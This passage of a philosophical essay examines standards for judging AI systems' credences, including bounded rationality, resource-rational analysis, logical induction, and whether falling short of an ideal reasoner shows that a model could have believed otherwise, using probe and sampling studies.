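The choice of distance measure also matters. The safe repair is 0.14 from the original credences in straight-line (Euclidean) distance, and the risky one is 0.20. But if distance is the sum of the changes, both repairs are 0.20 away, and a system told to make the smallest change would have no reason to prefer the safe one.

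This helps explain why making a real model consistent improved its accuracy so little in *Latent Coherence*. Like the move to 0.6 and 0.4, the repair in that study left some of the numbers unchanged and applied the whole correction to another, so it was not guaranteed to improve accuracy.

*Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* objects to another part of Staffel's case, the use of guaranteed betting losses to measure how well credences guide action. Suppose A is almost certainly true. A system with credences of 0.9 in A and 0.2 in not-A would pay up to $1.10 for a pair of tickets that together return exactly $1, so it can be made to lose 10 cents for certain. A system with credences of 0.2 and 0.8 has no such guaranteed loss, but anyone who acted on its credences would nearly always back the wrong side. Strictly proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, are a better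 measure of practical value because they would nearly always give the second system the worse score.

### When following the rules makes things worse

When a system can repair only some of its credences, it may be unable to follow one rule of ideal reasoning, and following the others isn't always the next best option. Daoust's *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* discusses a case from Staffel's work in which the evidence shows that P has a chance of 0.5, but the thinker is stuck with a credence of 0.6 in P. The thinker can still choose a credence in not-P. Choosing 0.4 would satisfy the laws of probability and give a total expected squared error of 0.52. Choosing 0.5 would break those laws but reduce the error to 0.51.

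It is well known that ideal rules for practical decisions can have disastrous results for people who aren't ideal. In *Should I pretend I'm perfect?*, Staffel (2017) extends the Bayesian model to non-ideal agents who form new credences, and shows that following the ideal rules doesn't always give them the best outcome either.

*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2022) points out that Bayesian updating can also make an incoherent agent less coherent. Suppose a system estimates how likely the buyer and seller of a sofa are to reach a deal, and how likely the buyer is to ask about delivery.

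| | Buyer asks | Buyer doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Deal | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| No deal | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| System's credence in the column as a whole | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The only fault is in the first column, where 0.20 and 0.20 should sum to 0.40, but the system's credence that the buyer asks is 0.30. Changing each credence by at most about 0.03 would fix it. If the buyer doesn't ask, the system divides 0.35 by 0.70 and ends with credences of 0.50 in both a deal and no deal, which are coherent. If the buyer asks, it divides 0.20 by 0.30 and ends with 0.67 for each. Each credence would then have to change by about 0.17 to restore coherence, five times as much as before. The system applied the same rule in both cases, and whether the rule helped depended on what the buyer did.

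Daoust also raises the more basic problem that the distance from the ideal may not exist. To compare a thinker with an ideal counterpart, we must give both the same evidence. Suppose you take a psychology test about a woman called Linda and rate "Linda is a bank teller and a feminist" as more likely than "Linda is a bank teller". You then learn from the research that you have broken a law of probability, so you sensibly trust your own probability judgments less and start to rely on experts. No ideal counterpart can know "I have broken a law of probability", because it would be false of an ideal reasoner, so there is no ideal response to compare with yours.

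Williamson argues that an ideal reasoner can't always have our evidence. His argument concerns an obscure logical truth, but a similar problem arises in much more ordinary cases. For example, a developer might tell a language model that it often makes mistakes with long multiplications, hoping that it will use a calculator. It is important to know whether the model responds well to this information, but we can't find out by measuring its distance from an ideal counterpart, which wouldn't make these mistakes.

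Daoust considers replacing the counterpart with an ideal adviser, who could know that the thinker is irrational. But the adviser would probably recommend quick rules of thumb rather than conditionalisation, so the advice wouldn't support the Bayesian ideal. Another option is to use approximation only for requirements that don't depend on evidence, which would still allow tests of whether a model's probabilities sum to 1. Daoust accepts that comparison with a counterpart still works in many other cases. The coin test is one of them, because none of the evidence is about the reasoner.

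### Bounded rationality

In *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, Thorstad starts from the reasoner's limits rather than an ideal. Nobody thinks a person ought to lift a five-ton boulder, and walking from Oxford to London can be irrational even for someone who could do it, because the train is much faster. Thorstad argues that mental abilities, and the time and effort of using them, affect what is rational in the same way. On this view, the main thing to judge is the process of reasoning, not just the belief it produces.

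On this view, it is often rational to use a heuristic, a simple procedure that ignores some of the evidence. A heuristic may be nearly as accurate as a full calculation and require far less computation. Sometimes it is more accurate, because a complicated rule can fit noise in past cases. Every heuristic fails on some problems, so failure on a laboratory puzzle is weak evidence that using the heuristic is irrational. A fair test would use the kind of problem that the reasoner normally faces.

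Thorstad denies that any of this depends on convention. A standard that accounts for limits can still require reasoners to be as accurate as those limits allow, and accuracy isn't a convention. Thorstad proposes holding fixed the limits set by the reasoner's cognitive architecture, the parts of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. Working memory capacity belongs to the architecture, but the choice of an unreliable heuristic doesn't, because the same mind could have used a better one. This distinction sorts most of Carr's examples correctly. Thorstad admits that the line isn't perfectly sharp, but compares it to the line between culpable and innocent ignorance, which most philosophers accept although they disagree about where it falls.

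The proposal is harder to apply to a language model. The computation per token and the length of text the model can process seem to be part of its architecture. The reasoning budget and access to a calculator don't, because they vary between uses. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are difficult to classify. They are constant across tasks, but they also contain its flaws, such as the bias towards high confidence that Zhao and colleagues traced inside two small models. Treating the weights as fixed would excuse almost all of the model's errors, but letting them vary would mean judging a different model.

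### Paying for accuracy

Resource-rational analysis makes bounded rationality something a tester can calculate. It belongs to a family of cognitive science methods that, as Thorstad explains, replaced an earlier practice of assuming as little as possible about a mind's limits. The researcher specifies the reasoner's goal, environment and limits, then finds the procedure with the best expected result after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses.

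Suppose the correct credence in a biased coin is 0.80, but the system can estimate it only by drawing random samples from the correct distribution and counting how many are "biased". With n samples, chance adds 0.80 × 0.20 ÷ n to its expected Brier score. If each sample costs as much as 0.0016 of Brier score, the total to minimise is

0.16 ÷ n + 0.0016 × n

This is lowest at ten samples, where the system's answer will typically miss 0.80 by about 0.13. If the system uses ten new samples to estimate the credence that the coin is fair, the sum of the two answers will typically differ from 1 by about 0.18. A tester using the ideal standard would report that the system is inaccurate and incoherent. By the resource-rational standard it has done nothing wrong, since removing those errors would take more computation than the added accuracy is worth. Thorstad calls the attempt to explain apparent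 irrationality in this way vindicatory epistemology.

The new standard can also reveal faults that the ideal one misses. In the invented-protein test, the models' posteriors were perfect, but they wasted resources by repeatedly rechecking correct answers.

The cost could become as flexible as an unknown prior. At 0.16 per sample, taking one sample would be best, and the system would be right to answer either 0 or 1. Researchers usually have to infer people's cost of thinking from their behaviour, which makes it easy to choose a cost that fits. An AI system's tokens have a price and take a measurable time, so a tester can fix the cost before seeing the answers.

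### Believing only what you can get right

Hughes, in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, judges a belief by whether the reasoner formed it reliably. A reasoner should form a belief about a question if it can do so reliably, and otherwise suspend judgment. Hughes compares an ordinary person with an imaginary unlimited agent called SuperMind. Suppose the evidence makes the probability of rain in Paris exactly 0.67745. SuperMind should believe that figure. The ordinary person can't reliably reach it, but can reliably put the probability between 0.5 and 0.8, and is perfectly rational to stop there.

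The word "can" covers only situations much like the actual one. With years of study and drugs that don't yet exist, you might be able to prove an extremely difficult theorem, but that doesn't mean you should believe it now. Likewise, a taxi driver on a busy roundabout doesn't have to work out 9 × 12. But someone who doesn't want to believe that a friend is a murderer can't use that reluctance as an excuse, even if they say it makes belief impossible. Hughes admits to not knowing what separates legitimate restrictions from illegitimate ones, so Carr's question about which circumstances to hold fixed remains partly unanswered.

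Hughes has a good reply to Carr's claim that we excuse some kinds of limit and not others. The same limit can be an excuse or not, depending on what it causes. Suspending judgment because you have too little computing power is rational, but guessing for the same reason is not. Likewise, someone with an incurable bias is rational to suspend judgment because of it, but irrational to form beliefs through it.

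For an AI system, this standard would measure whether the model answers the questions on which it is reliable and says "I don't know" to the rest. It would also treat Fictional Lagrange differently from an ordinary guesser. If a language model could answer a long calculation in one step and be right 99% of the time, Hughes would presumably count its answers as rational, even though no person could get them that way. The account covers only belief and suspension so far, so it can't yet be used to judge a credence of 0.643 against one of 0.967. A tester could approximate the standard for credences by asking the model for a range, then checking how wide the range is and whether it contains the correct posterior.

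### Betting on unfinished mathematics

None of these standards directly explains why 0.1 is a good credence for the distant digit of pi. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation by weakening the Dutch book test.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which the reasoner sets a price each day for tickets on mathematical statements. A ticket pays $1 if its statement is true. A separate program slowly proves theorems, which settles more and more of the tickets. A trader who knew every digit of pi could always make money, so they consider only traders whose strategies a computer can carry out reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

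Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this standard. Its prices converge and are coherent in the limit, though they may be incoherent on any particular day. It also learns to predict many theorems long before the other program proves them. If a series of far-off digits of pi has no pattern that a fast trader can exploit, the program's price for "this digit is a 7" approaches 0.1. A credence of 0.1 is good because nobody with comparable resources could profit from it, although an unlimited reasoner could.

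A tester could ask an AI system for quick credences about calculations and check whether a very simple program does better. About one in 28 numbers near a trillion is prime, so a model with no time to test each number might give each a 0.036 credence of being prime. A program that looked only at the last digit would easily beat that model, because none of those numbers ending in an even digit or a 5 is prime, while about one in 11 of those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 is. The model's fault would be ignoring a pattern it had time to notice, which is different from failing to factor a thirteen-digit number.

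The logical induction theorem is little use as a standard for passing a test. Its guarantees concern an endless series of days, so a logical inductor could price statements terribly throughout any real test. The published algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. A tester would have to choose a finite list of trading programs and a finite number of statements, and different choices could give different results.

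### Irrationality as lost utility

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, June 2026) tries to measure irrationality in language models directly. Qian and He wanted to distinguish a model with the wrong values from one that has the right values but fails to act on them. Their measure, rational value risk, is the expected utility of a rational reasoner's answers minus that of the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1.

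In the formal definition, the rational reasoner is the best that any setting of the model's parameters could achieve. This standard is limited, because a small network might not solve every problem even with the best settings. But nobody can calculate it, so for mathematics and programming Qian and He assume that a rational reasoner solves every problem. The measured gap is then the model's error rate. On problems from two 2025 mathematics competitions, it was 0.431 for GPT-5.5, 0.510 for GPT-5.2 and 0.997 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

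Calling this gap irrationality assumes what the experiment was supposed to show. The measure penalizes a model that lacks the necessary geometry exactly as much as one that finds the right solution but writes down the wrong number. It also ignores confidence, so a model that was right 57% of the time would get the same score whether it reported 57% or 100% confidence.

Conversation has no answer key, so Qian and He used another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in place of the rational reasoner. A judge compared each model's replies with reference replies. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own replies on one set of conversations, its gap was −0.002, which would mean it was slightly more rational than the rational reasoner. With an outside judge, the gap was 0.079. This method compares two limited systems, and the result depends partly on which model is the judge.

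The experiments on reasoning length are more informative, especially from a resource-rational point of view. On school mathematics problems, the error rate of Tülu-3-8B, a small open model, fell from 0.858 with no reasoning to 0.152 with a budget of 256 tokens, and to 0.123 with 2,048. If the model uses its whole budget, the first 256 tokens of reasoning average about 360 tokens used per extra correct answer, and the remaining tokens average about 62,000. Stopping at 256 makes the model slightly less rational by Qian and He's measure, but it is the better policy for anyone who values an extra correct answer at less than about 62,000 tokens.

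## Does falling short of the ideal show that a system could have believed otherwise?

Falling short of the ideal does not show that a system could have believed otherwise. Comparing the system with an ideal reasoner shows what the evidence supported, but only experiments on the system can settle whether it had any way to reach that answer.

The fact that an ideal reasoner with the same evidence would have believed p does not show that the system could have believed p. Suppose a program prints 0.50 whatever coin tosses it receives. After three heads, an ideal reasoner would assign a probability of 0.80 to the hypothesis that the coin is biased. The program received the same three heads, but nothing in it could turn them into 0.80. The claim about the ideal reasoner concerns how strongly three heads support a hypothesis, and it would be just as true if nobody had written the program.

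People who fall short of the ideal often could have believed otherwise, so the inference seems natural. When a colleague adds up a short bill wrongly, we assume she could have got it right. We base this on what people like her can usually do, not on what an ideal reasoner can do, since an ideal reasoner also knows digits of pi that no computer could calculate. To conclude that an AI system could have believed otherwise, a tester needs similar information about what that system can do.

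### Five senses of "could"

What a system could have believed depends on what we hold fixed, as in Carr's example of the overdue library books. For an AI system, there are at least five choices of what to hold fixed, and it helps to follow one wrong credence through each.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested whether Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, could tell if each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half did, and each of the others differed from a valid conclusion by one change in meaning, usually a switch between a statement and its negation. The model answered "YES" every time.

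Suppose the token probabilities for one invalid conclusion were 0.88 for "YES" and 0.12 for "NO". These figures are made up, but the results in the table are real. Whether a conclusion is valid is a matter of logic, so the ideal credence here is 0.

| What may change | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Repeat the run with the same input, weights and random draws | The same answer |
| The prompt | Try other prompts that contain no hint about this conclusion | 81% of answers right after four worked examples |
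| The amount of reasoning | Let the same model reason before answering | 90% right with up to 2,048 tokens |
| The tools | Let the model use a proof checker | The study didn't try this |
| The weights | Train the model on other arguments, then ask again | The study didn't try this |

If everything is held fixed, the model could not have answered differently. The same is true of its correct answers and of every answer a pocket calculator gives, so this sense of "could have" is too strict to be informative about the error.

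Changing the prompt is more informative, but the tester has to rule out trivial successes. A prompt that said the conclusion was invalid would probably produce "NO", which would show only that the model can repeat what it reads. A prompt that made the model say "NO" to everything would also correct this error, but it would make 600 right answers wrong. The 81% avoids both problems because the worked examples used other arguments and the test included both valid and invalid conclusions. But the 81% is an average, so to find out about this one conclusion, the tester would have to ask about it several times with different sets of examples.

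The worked examples helped mainly by correcting a bias towards "YES". Before a model computes token probabilities, it gives each candidate token a raw score. Call the score for "YES" minus the score for "NO" the margin, m. Considering only those two tokens,

probability of "YES" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m))

so a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Every margin in the test was above zero, which is why the model always chose "YES". But in 89% of pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, the valid one had the larger margin. When Villuri and colleagues subtracted a constant of about 2.93 from every margin, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Our example would fall from 2 to −0.93, and the credence from 0.88 to 0.28. The worked examples shifted the margins in much the same way and left their order largely unchanged.

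Reasoning raised accuracy further, to 90%, as it did for Gemma with the invented proteins. This shows that the model can produce more correct answers with the same weights when it has more steps, but not that it had those answers before it started reasoning. Adding irrelevant text of the same length instead would test whether the content of the reasoning matters.

If the system uses a proof checker, the tester would need to know which part of the system produced the success. If the model translates the premises into formal logic, calls the checker and reads the result correctly, the success is partly due to the model. If the tester translates the premises, the experiment mostly measures the checker.

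Further training gives the weakest sense in which a system could have believed otherwise. Successful training would show what a changed model could believe, and training can teach wrong answers as well as right ones. The larger Qwen3-4B answered 93% of the questions correctly without examples, but it has different weights, so its result isn't evidence of what the smaller model could learn.

### One right answer in thirty

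Random sampling can produce a right answer from a model that usually gives a wrong one, and people can easily mistake this for ability. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct 30 times which town in southeast Wales became a UNESCO World Heritage Site in 2000. It output Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once.

In one sense the model could have said Blaenavon, because it did. But a model that chose Welsh towns at random would also say Blaenavon occasionally. The same input and weights produced both answers, so the difference between them came from random sampling, not from different evidence.

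To test for sensitivity to evidence, the tester has to change the question and compare how often the model gives each answer. For example, the tester could ask which town in southeast Wales has a Roman amphitheatre (Caerleon). If Blaenavon still turns up about once in 30 answers, its appearance in the first set was probably noise. If its share is reliably higher for the UNESCO question, the model is responding to something in the question, though weakly. Distinguishing these two cases would take far more than 30 samples.

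The same comparison works for the logic test. An invalid conclusion with a margin of 2 would get a random "NO" 12% of the time, while a valid conclusion with a margin of 3.5 would get one 3% of the time. The difference between these rates would show whether the model was tracking validity, which a single "NO" could not.

### Answers that only a probe can find

A model's activations may also contain information about the right answer even when its output does not. Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on the activations to predict whether an answer was correct, then used the probe to choose among the 30 answers to each question. For the question about the Welsh town, the probe selected Blaenavon.

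The probe helped most where the model kept repeating one wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. On these questions, the model was right 11% of the time when it always wrote the most probable next token, and the probe's choice was right 53% of the time. That comparison overstates the probe's advantage, because it covers only questions whose most common answer is wrong. If the model gave just two different answers to such a question, a coin toss would pick the right one half the time. Where the model was mostly right, its most common answer was correct 99% of the time and the probe's choice only 89%. Over all the trivia questions, the probe's choice was still right more often than the most common answer, by 71% to 67%. So the probe did find information that counting answers misses, but much less than one would infer from the 53%.

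*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) offers a more careful measure. It defines a model's knowledge of a question as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, if Blaenavon is the correct answer and a method scores it above two of three wrong towns, the model's knowledge by that method is two thirds. The model has hidden knowledge if a method based on its internal activations measures more knowledge than every method based on its token probabilities. In tests of three open models on about 1,700 factual questions, the internal method measured 40% more knowledge on average in relative terms, with a gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

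In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Such an answer probably has less than a 0.3% chance of appearing in any one attempt, so more sampling would hardly help. Gekhman and colleagues, who describe the model as knowing these answers perfectly, had to add the correct answer to the list themselves before the probe could rank it. This is closer to recognising a name on a list than to recalling it, and it doesn't show that the model could have produced the answer itself.

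### What probes can't show

*Structured but Silent* (2026) concludes from such findings that information can get lost or distorted between a model's internal states and its words. The results of Villuri and colleagues suggest that less gets lost than it seems. Their small model always answered "YES", yet a probe of its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. The margin between the two answer tokens also separated them, with an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the information had therefore reached the output, but a badly placed threshold kept it from affecting the answers.

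Villuri and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the probe with the margin. If both do well and the answers are still bad, the threshold is wrong, and adjusting that one number can fix much of the problem. If only the probe does well, the model has information that doesn't reach its output. If neither does well, the probe hasn't found any information that could improve the answers. They tested this last case with a small maze, in which the model had to judge whether a series of moves led to a certain square. For paths of four to six moves, the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54, both close to chance. For two or three moves, the scores were 0.70 and 0.59. The low scores don't prove that the model can't solve the longer paths, because it might do so by writing down its position after every move.

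*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports a much wider gap in a medical test. A probe of Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's own answers caught only 45.1% of the hazards. The study subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 53 percentage points, which isn't a fair comparison because the share of hazards caught also depends on how readily the model raises an alarm. A model that ranks cases very well but has a strict threshold could produce both figures. Comparing the probe and the model at the same rate of false alarms would be fairer. The study also found that intervening on the model's internal workings could not correct its errors, so a tester may be able to read the right answer inside the model without being able to get the model to use it.

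In the flight task, too, probes could detect beliefs that the model was apparently not using. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) suggests how this can happen. It found that probes for whether a mathematics problem was solvable relied on different internal patterns from probes for what the model would say about the problem.

Some probes may not be detecting knowledge. When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models' bad answers were often fragments, which anyone could recognize without examining the model's internal states. Orgad and colleagues also found that a probe trained on one kind of task rarely outperformed the model's token probabilities on another. This is further evidence against a single internal marker of truth.

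### Does "ought to believe" imply "can believe"?

One might try to defend the original inference with an argument from philosophy. If an ideal reasoner would believe p, then the system ought to believe p. "Ought" implies "can", because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. So the system can believe p.

William Alston used the same principle in 1988 to argue in the opposite direction. As the lecture notes *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 2* (2011) explain, Alston held that people have duties about belief only if they have voluntary control over what they believe, and that they have too little control. He argued that we can't control belief just by deciding to, as when we raise an arm, or right away by doing something else, as when we pull a handle to open a door, or over several months, as when we lose weight. Looking for more evidence may lead to a belief, but we don't choose which one, and long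 campaigns to talk ourselves into something rarely work. As Chrisman (2008) illustrates in *Ought to Believe*, you can't simply decide to believe that the United States is still a British colony, however large a bribe you're offered.

The lecture notes object that this argument proves too much, because if having a reason to do something also requires voluntary control over it, nobody has a reason to believe anything. Chrisman accepts that we can't believe at will, but denies that every "ought" requires that kind of control. "You ought to believe the Earth is round" may be a standard for criticising beliefs, not an instruction to carry out. In much the same sense, a clock ought to show the right time even though it has no control over whether it does.

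Voluntary control is a distraction for AI systems. A language model will readily write that the United States is a British colony if a user asks it to, but that readiness is a reason to doubt that the sentence expresses a belief. Chrisman discusses a more useful kind of control from Matthias Steup's work, on which a belief is free if the person would have given it up for a good reason. A tester can check for something similar in a model by changing the evidence.

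Mizrahi, in *Does 'ought' imply 'can' from an epistemic point of view?*, argues against the principle itself with a case based on a film. A court convicts Lara of murder because of fingerprints, DNA, ballistics, an eyewitness and a clear motive. Her husband John knows all this but can't believe she did it. Mizrahi stipulates that she is guilty, and concludes that John ought to believe something he can't. John has the general ability to believe that someone is a murderer, just as a person under anaesthetic has the general ability to form beliefs, but he lacks the specific ability to believe it of Lara now.

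One objection is that John could believe Lara committed murder but refuses to face it. Mizrahi replies that John has real reasons for doubt, since he has been married to Lara for years and thinks her incapable of murder. But people often believe things they have some reason to doubt, so these reasons don't show that he can't believe it. Mizrahi adds that John gives his reasons too much weight, which doesn't show that he is unable to weigh them differently.

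Wedgwood (2013), in *Rational 'ought' implies 'can'*, defends the principle by distinguishing many kinds of "ought" and "can" and holding that every kind of "ought" implies some kind of "can". The rational "ought" concerns the beliefs and reasoning of a particular agent at a particular time. If this is right, Mizrahi's case shows at most that the rational "ought" doesn't imply the specific ability John lacks. It could still imply a weaker one.

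*Ought-Implies-Can in Context* (Bradley 2024) gives the most useful account for testing AI. Like Carr, Bradley lets the meaning of "ought" vary with context, and adds the case of blame. Suppose a student has a paper due in three minutes and has not started it. "You ought to hand it in on time" is true as an ideal but false as advice, because advice has to be something the student can follow. Whether it is fair as blame depends on why the student can't do it. It is fair if the student went to the cinema the night before, but not if the student has been in a coma for a month.

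Comparing a system with an ideal reasoner shows only what the system ideally ought to believe, and this ideal "ought" doesn't imply "can". The "ought" of advice does imply "can", but a tester would have to show that the system was able to believe p before applying that "ought", so using it to prove the ability would be circular. Where blame is in question, it may belong to someone other than the system. For example, if a developer turned off a model's reasoning to save money, complaints about its bad logic should go to the developer.

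### If no evidence can move it

Helton (2020) uses the same principle in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* to argue that a mental state is a belief only if its owner can revise it in response to strong evidence against it, when nothing undermines that evidence. Anyone who believes something ought to revise the belief when they get such evidence, and if they ought to, they can. A state that its owner can't revise in this way may be something else, such as a supposition or a pretence.

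In Helton's example, Sheryl correctly believes that the farmers' market is on Fridays. Then a small brain injury leaves her unable to change her mind, and the market moves to Sundays. She sees the flyers, her friends tell her, and she visits on a Sunday by accident, but she still turns up every Friday. Most people would say that Sheryl believes the market is on Fridays, since she sincerely says so, acts on it and draws conclusions from it. Helton argues that these signs aren't enough to establish belief, because a person absorbed in a long and elaborate fantasy may show all of them.

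Helton uses "can" in a precise sense that depends on a person's current mental mechanisms and skills. Someone who doesn't know Mandarin can't read it in this sense, even if they could guess a translation correctly or take a course. A person working at the limit of their mental capacity has no duty to see where a long proof leads. But moods, feelings and other beliefs don't count as limits. A juror who dislikes the defendant too much to see that he is innocent still ought to change her mind. The same applies to John if only his trust in Lara stands in his way, so Helton could say that he can, in this sense, believe she is guilty.

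For a language model, this rules out lucky samples and further training. It allows new evidence in the prompt, and probably time to reason, since reasoning uses skills the model already has. The weights are the hard part because they contain both the model's skills and what it has learned about Welsh towns. Helton would hold the skills fixed but not the stored facts, and nobody knows how to separate the two cleanly.

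The model that always answered "YES" differs from Sheryl, despite the resemblance. Helton counts becoming less confident as a revision, and the model's probability for "YES" was usually lower when the conclusion was invalid. But that comparison is between separate questions. A direct test of revision would give the model a good reason to doubt an answer it had already given.

Suppose that a model gives a probability of 0.90 to the market being on Friday, and that no notice, timetable or photograph changes it, however long the model reasons. On Helton's view the 0.90 isn't a belief, so it can't be an irrational one. Oddly, this means that a fairly stubborn model would have irrational beliefs but a completely stubborn one would not. Helton accepts this result for Sheryl, and it may be right about the nature of belief, but the 0.90 is equally inaccurate whether or not it counts as a belief.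 It still misleads a shopper who trusts the model and finds an empty square on Friday, and a tester can still score it.

It would also be hard to establish that no evidence could change a model's credence. The model might have good reason to distrust an unsigned notice, and a tenth kind of evidence might succeed after nine have failed. Some credences should never change, such as credence in the claim that nothing is both round and square, because no evidence could count against it. Helton allows such states to be beliefs. Her condition is also only a necessary one, so a credence that can change isn't necessarily a belief. A model that abandons its answer whenever a user objects is responding to the objection, not to evidence.

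### Right answers without the evidence

Matching the ideal reasoner doesn't show that a system would have answered differently given different evidence. The model that always said "YES" was right on all 600 valid conclusions. A program that always prints 0.80 gives the ideal answer after three heads, but it would also print 0.80 after three tails.

Including invalid conclusions exposes the first model but might not expose a better one. When Villuri and colleagues hid the premises, a probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the model saw the premises. Many of the invalid conclusions were apparently implausible on their own. Hiding the premises lowered the score much more, from 0.915 to 0.592, when an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped. A model could therefore do well on the mixed test mostly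 by judging what sounds likely. A stricter test would keep the conclusion and change the premises, so only a system that used the premises would change its answer.

A system can also respond to the evidence and still get the answers wrong. Villuri and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't. With one ordering of the options, the model favoured "B" more strongly for the invalid conclusion than for the valid one in about 97% of pairs. It was distinguishing valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but with the letters swapped.
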